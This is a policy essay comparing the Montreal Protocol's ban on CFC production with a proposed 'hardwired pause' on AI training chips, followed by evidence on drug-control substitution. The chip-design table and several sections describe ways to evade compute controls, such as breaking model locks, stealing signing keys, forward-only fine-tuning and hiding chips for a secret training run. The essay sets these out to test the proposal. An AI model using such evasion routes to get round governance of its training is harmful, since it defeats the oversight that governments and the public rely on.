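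A limit on growth could apply to computation or to capability. If a limit let computation double each year while methods improved sixfold, effective compute would grow twelvefold, so an allowance that sounds modest could permit very rapid progress. Even if computation did not grow, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the recent frontier pace of 0.55. Limiting the growth of capability directly would require a reliable way to detect a breach. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases where the pace had not changed, so a government could hardly suspend its own next cut on that evidence alone.

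## Banning production at the source: ozone-depleting chemicals and AI chips

Limits on making a product are often easier to enforce than limits on using it, because there are usually far fewer makers than users. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 took this approach to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its members have since cut their production and use of those chemicals by nearly 99%. In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a similar ban on chips that can train AI models.

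### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Hundreds of millions of households owned something that contained CFCs, but only a few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

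The protocol capped each country's production and its consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A government could work out both figures from factory and customs records, without tracking who owned refrigerators or other products that contained the chemicals. The protocol weighted each ton by the chemical's damage to ozone, so a ton of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, counted as one, and a ton of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counted as ten.

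Richer countries at first agreed only to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level starting in 1989, then cut them by 20% in 1993 and 50% in 1998. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, including those that voted against it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for lowering its ceiling on computation.

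Poorer countries with low consumption received about ten more years, so their deadline for ending CFCs was 2010. From 1991, richer countries also paid the poorer countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. China and India did not sign in 1987 and joined only after governments had agreed on the fund. In 1999, the fund's committee approved $150 million for China to close its CFC production.

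From 1990, members also banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. A country outside the agreement therefore couldn't make CFCs for members, and it would soon run short if it didn't make its own. But the staggered deadlines encouraged smuggling. In the mid-1990s, traders brought CFCs into the United States from countries where making them was still legal.

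### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. HCFCs were a quick substitute, but they later had to be phased out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The table shows one refrigerant from each family, with the values the protocol uses.

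| Refrigerant | Ozone damage (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) | Limit in richer countries | Limit in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Ended 1996 | Ended 2010 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 99.5% cut by 2020, end in 2030 | End in 2040, after a small allowance for repairs |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

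The protocol originally measured chemicals by how much they deplete ozone. HFCs counted as zero on that measure, so tightening the schedule could not have limited them. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the protocol and counted them by their warming effect. Members could reuse the existing meetings, fund and trade rules, but the amendment came 29 years after the original agreement.

The substitutes created a new problem, but they also made the ban acceptable because people could keep their refrigerators. The proposal for AI chips relies on a similar compromise.

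### Illegal CFC-11

Every member was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so its concentration should have fallen steadily, even as the remainder leaked out of old foam and equipment. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

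Faster leakage from old products or a change in high-altitude air movement could have had a similar effect, so Montzka and colleagues compared measurements from different places. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, suggesting new emissions in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases. The team estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. Changes in the upper atmosphere might have accounted for as much as half of that increase, but new production was the most likely explanation.

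Spread through the whole atmosphere, 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would add about half a molecule to every trillion molecules of air. At the time, about 230 of every trillion were already CFC-11. The monitoring stations could detect such a small change because they had measured the gas in the same way for decades.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from a source of CFC-11, the concentration at a station jumped. The researchers combined these jumps with computer models of the wind to work out where the gas came from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40 to 60% of the global rise. Many other regions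 had no station near enough to show whether they had contributed.

By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found supporting evidence on the ground. It reported in 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. CFC-11 was cheap and worked well, and a small plant can make it from common industrial chemicals. China had closed its large CFC factories years earlier, so small producers that governments did not know about had replaced the few they knew how to monitor.

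China tightened enforcement after these reports. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year. The violation had lasted several years, but atmospheric monitoring exposed it without inspectors having to find a factory first. This kind of monitoring would not detect a secret AI training run.

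### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the working paper on the "hardwired pause." Three of them, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, wrote the article in Mint. Under the proposal, governments would register existing chips that can train models and keep them from training frontier models while factories switched to chips that can only run approved models. Researchers could still use some of the existing chips for declared, transparent work at internationally governed "scientific preserves."

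Like the Montreal Protocol, the plan restricts a few makers and offers users a substitute. But ozone damage depends on the total amount of gas released, so giving poorer countries ten more years added to the damage without defeating the agreement. In AI, a single country with enough chips could train a forbidden model during its extra years. Later deadlines for poorer countries would therefore be much more dangerous for training-capable chips, though these countries could receive early supplies of inference chips instead.

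### What would stop a chip from training

Running a model and training it use much of the same arithmetic, mainly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. To train a model, a chip runs it forwards to get an output, then works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. This takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same text, and more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including a record of recent changes, while a compressed model can run on half a byte per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes to train this way and half a terabyte to run, before counting temporary results.

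Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including locking chips to particular models and fixing the groups in which chips can connect.

| Design | Why training would be hard | How someone might get around it |
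|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuits | The owner cannot change them | Have a factory make chips with different weights |
| Lock to approved models | The chip accepts only weights with a valid digital signature | Break the lock or steal the signing key |
| Slow or fixed links between chips | Chips cannot share results fast enough to train a large model together | Add other links, or use training methods that need less communication |

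Building the weights into the circuits is the most secure of these designs, because no software update can alter a circuit. Its lower power use would also be a commercial advantage. Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that existing chips use most of the system's power to repeatedly fetch hundreds of billions of weights from memory. They propose a chip with the weights wired in, which would not need to fetch them. But they assessed the design from its circuit layout, which is weaker evidence than tests of a manufactured chip.

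The first chip made by a start-up called Taalas has a model with eight billion weights built into it. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, so the approach works at a small scale but is less certain for frontier models. According to the newsletter *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can switch to another model by changing two of about 100 metal layers, and have new chips ready in roughly two months. This makes the business more practical, but inspectors would have to check which model each batch contained, because a factory could put in an unapproved model almost as easily.

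An "inference-only" label does not establish that a chip resists training. *The Pulse™*, another newsletter, describes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as inference-only and reports a claim that it delivers more performance per watt than the best current parts. That efficiency is a reason to buy the chip for inference, but it does not prove that a determined engineer could not train on it. A chip that can multiply any table of numbers and store changed weights can probably do some training, however slowly.

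A chip that blocked only the backward calculation would still allow fine-tuning. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can fine-tune a model with forward passes alone. Their program changed all the weights slightly at random, ran the model to see whether its error rose or fell, and adjusted the weights accordingly. They used it to adapt models with up to 66 billion weights. Adapting an existing model is much easier than training a frontier model from scratch, but the result means a secure chip must also prevent its owner from changing the weights. Designers would have to limit any adjustable part that customers used to adapt a built-in model.

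It is fairly well established that a chip with fixed weights cannot train a new version of the model it runs, but much less certain that a flexible chip could stay locked for ten years in a building controlled by a government that wanted to unlock it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their proposed mechanisms are not ready, particularly those requiring hardware changes. Inference chips could also help someone cheat without being converted, by producing practice problems and answers for training on other machines.

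### The supply chain

The plan's safest assumption is that a few governments could stop production of today's training chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers, a factory builds the processor in layers, and a packaging plant joins it to stacks of fast memory. Few companies can carry out any of these steps at the required quality.

| Stage or material | Main suppliers |
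|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, using mirrors from Zeiss of Germany |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale or quality |
| Silicon wafers | Several firms, including Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic |

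In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places. One ASML machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so delivering one secretly would be difficult. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, says in *Building the Pause Button* that these machines also have remote kill switches. The switches could help in an emergency, but a country that expected one would have a strong reason to build its own machines.

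Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking chips would work at present. Each chip would be followed from fabrication through packaging to its final site, transfers outside the system would normally be refused, and governments would halt any factory that inspectors could not track. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is not yet feasible. But if better methods let developers do the same training on simpler chips, smaller factories would become useful, and these would be easier to hide. *The Closing Window* adds the more speculative possibility of a new manufacturing technique that does not require huge factories.

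The replacements might also avoid the production bottlenecks that the proposal relies on. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan, 2026) describes an inference chip, the HTX-301, that needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced TSMC packaging or leading-edge processor manufacturing. Many more factories could therefore supply such chips, which would help owners give up their old ones sooner. But the governments that control the bottlenecks would have less power over who made the new chips and what models they ran.

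Machines that make chips may need tighter control than the chips themselves. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, notes that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. A country could join an agreement, build a supply chain with the other members' help, and then leave. The treaty would therefore allow chip sales between members by default, but not sales of the equipment for making them. The Montreal Protocol had a milder version of this rule, under which members were to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members.

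### The chips that already exist

A production ban leaves the existing stock in place. CFCs kept leaking from old refrigerators and foam for decades after factories stopped making them, and chips already built for training could likewise keep training models. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of chips.

The existing chips would take longer to wear out than their short lives suggest, because most of them are new. If every chip lasted six years and production had doubled each year until the pause, only about 11% of the stock would be gone after three years, and about half after five. Owners who could not buy replacements would also try to make their chips last longer. To reduce the danger quickly, governments would have to buy back or switch off working chips.

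A census that found 95% of the world's AI chips would still miss about a million of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates exist. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of that total, so the missing chips would be enough for ten training runs of that size if their owners could bring them together. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

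Fithian replies that these are expensive goods that leave extensive records. A business that spends $10 million on computers normally reports the purchase so that it can deduct the cost from its taxes. Tax records should therefore help a government find its own companies' chips. They are less reassuring to a rival, because a government that wanted to hide chips could also falsify or withhold them. Sales records from foreign suppliers would be more useful, because the buyer's government does not control them.

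His stronger reply is that a frontier training run is too large to disguise as other work, and missing chips scattered among thousands of offices would not be enough for one. He is right about current methods, but hiding a run becomes easier as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the equivalent of Astra's 100,000-chip run would need only about 400 chips after five years, and a run ten times as large would need about 4,000. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that hiding a violation could become easier, and say the length of the pause would depend partly on how fast efficiency improves. Their decade-long pause is therefore plausible only if it also slows the improvement in methods, or if governments remove most of the old chips well before it ends.

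### China's chipmaking

China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. According to Fithian, it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still depends on foreign components, and the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He thinks building a complete domestic supply chain in secret would be very hard if foreign intelligence agencies were looking for it.

But China does not need to match every part of the best foreign chip to train a model. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. If this is correct, the plan cannot rely on Nvidia's sales records to find all the relevant hardware. China may still need foreign machines or materials to make such chips, since a company can design a chip it cannot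 manufacture alone. The same article reports that American restrictions have largely cut Chinese developers off from newer, more powerful chips, so a shortage remains.

The main answer is that the plan assumes China is willing to pause, so inspectors could visit Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. If China refused and openly expanded production, Fithian says that other countries could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday also suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. This would be a unilateral concession of the kind Charles Osgood recommended during the Cold War. It would probably be brief, since China could use the time to catch up.

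### Monopoly and research

A pause would also protect the companies that already have the best models. Their customers could buy chips that ran only approved models, and no newcomer could legally train a better one. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position.

The United States' tax on CFCs is a precedent for dealing with this problem. The Montreal Protocol restricted the supply of CFCs before demand disappeared, which allowed their makers to charge more. The tax, introduced in 1990, captured part of this windfall and encouraged buyers to switch. Governments could tax the owners of approved models, cap their prices or require them to license the weights to competing chipmakers. They would also have to decide who approves the models, since a company whose model was left off the list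 might lose its business for a decade.

Fixed weights also create a safety problem. If users discovered a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its developer could not correct the weights, because they would be part of the chip's circuits. The developer could add outside filters or replace the chips. Taalas's two-month production time would make replacement faster, but replacing the chips across a whole country would not be cheap. Governments would probably want to test a model for much longer before building millions of chips around it.

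The scientific preserves would let researchers study such flaws and develop safer models. Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, the difficult task that inference-only chips were meant to avoid. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips do only inference. Verifying training is arguably harder, she writes, but would allow some training to continue. A few supervised sites would be a sensible place to develop those methods, because inspectors could stay there permanently and an error would involve far fewer chips than one in the wider economy.

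## Substitution in drug control

Substitution is a shift to another product, place or input after a government restricts the original one. People who can no longer misuse a prescription painkiller may buy heroin, production may move to another country, and makers may replace a controlled ingredient with a legal one that does the same job. Drug-policy experts call this the "balloon" effect, according to the American Economic Association, because pressure in one place makes the problem reappear in another. China's illegal CFC-11 plants are an example from outside drug control. Drug researchers have no equivalent of atmospheric monitoring, so they must infer substitution from deaths, prices and police seizures.

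### A measure of substitution

Suppose a measure removes an amount of harm *R* from the market it targets, and a share *s* of that harm returns by other routes. The net reduction is

*R*(1 − *s*)

If closing a laboratory prevents 1,000 deaths a year and substitutes cause 300 new ones, *s* is 0.3 and the net reduction is 700 deaths. If *s* is 1, the number of deaths doesn't change, and if *s* is 1.5, the closure adds 500 deaths a year.

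The value of *s* depends on both how many people switch to the substitute and how dangerous it is. If a fraction *f* of users switch to a drug that is *k* times as deadly per user, and the rest stop, then *s* = *f* × *k*. For example, if a quarter of users switch to a drug five times as deadly, *s* is 1.25, so deaths rise even though most users have stopped.

Nobody can observe *s* directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the measure. Researchers usually estimate it by looking for a sudden break in a trend or by comparing places that the measure affected to different degrees. The estimate also depends on when they look, since suppliers need time to adjust.

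### Morphine and heroin in China

While China suppressed opium under its agreements with Britain, dealers sold morphine and later heroin there, often in pills advertised as cures for opium addiction. Opium is about a tenth morphine by weight, so smugglers who switched to morphine could carry the same dose in a much smaller package. Much of the morphine and heroin came from licensed factories abroad.

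A League of Nations committee put legitimate world demand for opium- and cocaine-based drugs at about 39 tons a year between 1925 and 1929, and found that licensed factories had exported 100 tons of opiates to unknown destinations (Buxton, 2008, *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime*). If most of those 100 tons were morphine and heroin, they took roughly 1,000 tons of opium to make.

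An international convention that took effect in 1928 required a certificate for each import and an authorisation for each export. Licensed heroin production fell from 20,000 pounds in 1926 to 2,200 in 1931. Some manufacturers moved to Turkey, which had not yet joined the system.

China was an important market for the diverted drugs, but nobody knows what share it received. No reliable counts exist of Chinese morphine and heroin users from before and after the opium campaign, so *s* cannot be calculated. Some smokers probably switched because of the campaign, but others may have switched simply because the new drugs were cheap and strong.

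### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

American data from the 1990s show much more clearly how fast a market can recover. Illegal laboratories made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold remedies. Only nine factories in the world produced them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In the 18 months to the end of 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for traffickers. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two American distributors that had supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide.

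The effect was large. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, report that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests went most of the way back to theirs within 18 months.

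This evidence suggests that *s* was close to zero at first and close to 1 a year and a half later. The action still prevented about four and a half months' worth of hospital admissions, if admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months. The evidence that the DEA caused the initial drop is strong, because several separate measures changed sharply at the same time. The reason for the recovery is less certain, though Dobkin and Nicosia suggest that producers found substitutes.

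Congress closed a loophole for ephedrine tablets in 1993 but left pseudoephedrine tablets unregulated, according to a U.S. Department of Justice page. This gave traffickers an obvious substitute. A DEA paper summarised by the Office of Justice Programs also describes traffickers turning to substitute ingredients and to other distributors, domestic and foreign.

Many states later restricted the sale of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine. The laws took effect at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. The paper estimates that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but it finds no evidence that people used less of the drug. Large Mexican producers could supply the same customers, and when Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine,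 they switched to a recipe that did not need it. The state laws still benefited people who lived next to laboratories, which often caught fire or contaminated the building.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

On 9 August 2010 Purdue Pharma began shipping only a new version of its painkiller OxyContin that was harder to misuse, and deaths from heroin began to rise almost immediately. OxyContin pills release the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who wanted the full dose at once had crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder. The new version turned gummy when crushed, while the price and active ingredient stayed the same.

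In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point, rather than assuming that the reformulation mattered. The most likely turning point for heroin deaths was September 2010. National shipments of oxycodone, which had been rising steadily, stopped rising in the same quarter. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks had a significant downturn then, which makes a general change in prescribing an unlikely cause.

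They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths rose most where both had been high. In those states, the new trend was steep enough to double the old heroin death rate in about a year and a half.

The conclusion that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death" (*s* = 1) is less certain than it sounds. It rests on finding no clear break in the combined death rate for the whole country, but noisy data could have hidden a moderate benefit. The combined rate grew more slowly after the reformulation in three of the four groups of states, all except the group where both oxycodone and heroin had been common.

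Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reached a similar result with a different method, based on surveys of OxyContin misuse before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most misuse, but there was less evidence of a matching fall in total opioid deaths.

This could have happened even if most users did not switch. In a survey of 244 people who entered treatment for OxyContin abuse after the change, about a third said they had responded by switching to other drugs, and about 70% of those, or roughly 23% of the group, had chosen heroin. If the others had all stopped misusing opioids, heroin would have to be about 4.3 times as deadly per user as OxyContin to bring *s* up to 1. People who seek treatment aren't typical, so this is only an illustration.

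*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) argues that earlier work overlooked generic oxycodone, which people could still crush, and that users moved to it instead of going directly to heroin. In that account, the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. But total oxycodone shipments stopped rising in 2010, which is hard to explain if generics replaced all the lost OxyContin. Even the paper's account implies a value of *s* near 1, with generic oxycodone instead of heroin as the substitute.

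Alpert noted at the time that the new pill might still bring later benefits by preventing people from starting to misuse opioids. Any such benefit is hard to detect because fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, began to replace heroin in 2013. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 260,024 of the 496,716 opioid overdose deaths between 2016 and 2023 would not have happened if fentanyl's involvement had stayed at its 2016 level. This estimate shows how deadly a shift to a stronger drug can be, but not how much of the shift any drug policy caused.

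### Fentanyl and the bargaining with China

Fentanyl needs no farmland, and its strength makes it easy to smuggle. In the 2010s, sellers in China mailed it directly to American buyers. China banned individual versions of the drug, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal. In May 2019, after pressure from the United States, China controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class. Direct shipments largely stopped.

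Chinese suppliers instead sold criminal groups in Mexico precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. This trade had begun before 2019, and the ban made it more important. Synthetic opioids killed about 36,000 Americans in 2019 and more than 70,000 a year by 2022. The class-wide ban failed to prevent that increase, but it may not have caused it. Fentanyl was still spreading from the eastern states to the west, and the pandemic disrupted treatment and left more people using drugs alone.

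The governments then repeated the process with precursors. China, which had controlled two in 2018, added three in September 2024 and two in July 2025, while producers moved to chemicals from earlier steps in the synthesis. Midgette and Reuter, writing for Brookings (2024), cite the wide array of substitute precursors as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based drugs.

Cooperation has also depended on other disputes. China suspended counter-narcotics talks in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and resumed them in November 2023. Two years later it began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to North America, and the United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US government welcomed Chinese export controls on two more precursors, according to the news agency AP. This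 is a bargain in stages, but unlike the opium agreement of 1911, it has no baseline, schedule or joint inspection.

### Did a supply shock reduce American deaths?

Fentanyl deaths in the United States began to fall in mid-2023, after 15 years of growth. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports 81,250 deaths from all opioids in 2022, 79,002 in 2023 and 53,772 in 2024, with 39,931 in early, partial data for 2025. If Chinese controls on precursors caused much of this decline, they would be among the most successful measures in the history of drug control.

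Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that supply fell sharply. The purity of fentanyl powder the DEA seized dropped from about 25% in 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. On a Reddit forum for fentanyl users, mentions of a "drought" rose 10 to 15 times in 2023, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. Peter Reuter, a co-author of the paper, told the site that prices had not gone down, as they would have if demand had collapsed. He also thought that naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, could not account for the numbers.

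Deaths fell in Canada too. Canadian producers make much of their own fentanyl, while Mexican groups supply the United States, and both buy precursors from China. Jonathan Caulkins, another co-author, told the Washington Examiner (*Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*) that China was therefore the common factor, "whether it was official action or otherwise". It may have been something other than official action, because deaths began to fall about six months before China resumed counter-narcotics talks.

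In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by region. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell.

| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity fell by 55% (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
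| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. Purity and deaths fell together in the second period, but many other things were also changing steadily as the pandemic receded. Dasgupta and colleagues found that overdose deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer sentiment, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity. Inflation is unlikely to cause overdoses in this way, and when Dasgupta and colleagues removed the shared trends, both economic correlations changed sign.

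The purity figures are doubtful. In 2023 the DEA began to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than the powder sold on the street, so part of the apparent rise and fall may come from the choice of samples. This weakens the evidence for a supply shock. It also weakens the regional test, because a poor measure of purity would not track deaths closely even if purity affected them. The test also had only 12 to 15 months of data in each period. In British Columbia, where local drug-checking services supply better data, deaths rose with fentanyl concentration, though the size of the effect varied greatly between districts.

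Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, used a different measure of supply, fentanyl's share of drug seizures. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while the opioid death rate halved. They calculate that the falling share was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the decline. However, they counted seizures regardless of purity, and their method compares states within the same month, so it would largely miss a fall in potency that affected the whole country at once.

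Dowell and colleagues, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, emphasise two other causes. Once fentanyl had replaced nearly all the heroin in a region, few users were left to be newly exposed to it, so the risk to each user stopped rising. The number of people at risk had also been shrinking, because doctors prescribed fewer opioids and many of those most at risk had already died. Other researchers point to naloxone, to users smoking fentanyl instead of injecting it, and to sedatives that dealers mix into it. The Cato Institute, which is sceptical of drug enforcement, had stressed safer habits and naloxone, but later also discussed a temporary supply shock as a possible contributor.

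A fall in supply probably contributed to the decline in opioid deaths in at least some places, but the evidence does not support a firm estimate of its share. The Partnership to End Addiction notes that Vangelov and colleagues cannot explain why traffickers haven't found other ingredients or suppliers by now. Recovery took at most 18 months after the 1995 action against methamphetamine, whereas opioid deaths were still falling in 2025. Fentanyl precursors may be unusually hard to replace, but one would also expect a decline this long if much of it had other causes.

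Lower purity also isn't the same as a smaller supply. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that dealers may be selling as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each. Some bags now contain medetomidine, a veterinary sedative that complicates overdose treatment. A calculation of *s* would have to include the harm from medetomidine, which a count of fentanyl deaths doesn't fully capture.

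### Methaqualone and Afghan opium

Methaqualone is the usual example of a drug that governments removed from a market. This sedative, sold in the United States as Quaalude, was one of the country's most widely misused drugs by 1980. Colombian traffickers bought the powder from legitimate factories in Europe and Asia and pressed it into counterfeit tablets. Gene Haislip, a DEA official, visited the governments of the producing countries and persuaded them to stop or restrict production. The last American manufacturer stopped making the drug around the end of 1983, Congress banned it in 1984, and soon it had almost disappeared from American streets.

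The success was local. In South Africa, where people smoke crushed methaqualone tablets, illegal laboratories kept supplying the drug, and in 2016 Indian investigators seized more than 20 tonnes of tablets at a secret factory. Chemists could evidently make the drug without the old suppliers. Some American users probably moved to other sedatives such as Valium, but no study comparable to those on OxyContin has measured how many. The factory closures, the ban and a change in fashion came close together, so their effects are hard to separate.

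The Taliban's ban on poppy growing in Afghanistan, announced in April 2022, cut production of a drug by far more. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its November 2025 survey that Afghan farmers had planted 10,200 hectares of poppy, compared with more than 230,000 in 2022. Opium production fell from about 6,200 tonnes to about 300. Poppy fields are visible in satellite images, so there is little doubt about the size of the cut.

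Farmers in Myanmar increased opium production from about 800 tonnes in 2022 to 1,010 in 2025. The increase replaced less than 4% of the lost Afghan crop. The total share replaced is higher, because satellite images also show large new poppy fields in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. If these fields yielded 1,000 tonnes a year, for example, the total would be about 20%.

The fall in Afghan opium production has not necessarily reduced harm yet. The UN office estimated that Afghans held 13,200 tonnes of opiates at the end of 2022, enough to meet demand until 2027. Traffickers in the region have also turned to methamphetamine, and seizures of it in and around Afghanistan were about 50% higher at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. The ban cut farmers' income from opium from $1.36 billion in 2022 to $110 million in 2023, and China's experience after 1917 suggests that many farmers would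 plant poppies again if the Taliban lost control or needed the money.

### Where substitution was small

Drugs with few producers are easier to control, but that isn't enough. Methaqualone and ephedrine both came from a few factories. Doctors could prescribe other sedatives, so governments could let methaqualone production end. But millions of people wanted cold remedies made with ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and drug companies resisted controls on these ingredients, so legal production continued and traffickers could divert some of the supply.

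Drug controls are more likely to fail when a substitute is already established. The best evidence comes from comparing states after OxyContin was changed. Among states that had used a lot of oxycodone, combined deaths slowed where heroin had been scarce but not where it had been common. The difference was statistically significant, and the same pill went on sale in every state, but the two groups of states may have differed in other ways.

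A ban's breadth also affects how easily producers can get around it. After China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class, slightly altering the molecule no longer evaded the law, but each addition to the list of controlled precursors left the ingredients for other recipes legal. Banning every possible ingredient would interfere with ordinary chemistry, since many of the simpler chemicals have legitimate uses.

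Apparent successes are harder to judge over longer periods. In 2006 the United States tightened controls on potassium permanganate, which traffickers use to purify cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, purity fell by 35%, and neither had substantially recovered by April 2011. The effect lasted much longer than that of the methamphetamine action. But Colombia was destroying coca crops in those years and Mexico had begun a military campaign against traffickers, so the chemical controls may explain only part of it.

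A measure can be worthwhile even if some substitution occurs. Heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia around the start of 2001, and deaths from it fell steeply. Reuter told Filter that a fair reading of the evidence would show substantial benefits, "even though methamphetamine use increased in the immediate aftermath." If he is right, *s* was above zero but well below 1.

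## Substitution in AI development

If governments capped large training runs, developers would look for other ways to reach the same capability, much as methamphetamine producers did when ephedrine ran short. They could use more computation after pre-training or when running the model, train on a stronger model's output, spread training over many small sites, or build on published weights. No government has tried such a cap. The closest real test is the United States' effort since 2022 to limit China's access to AI chips.

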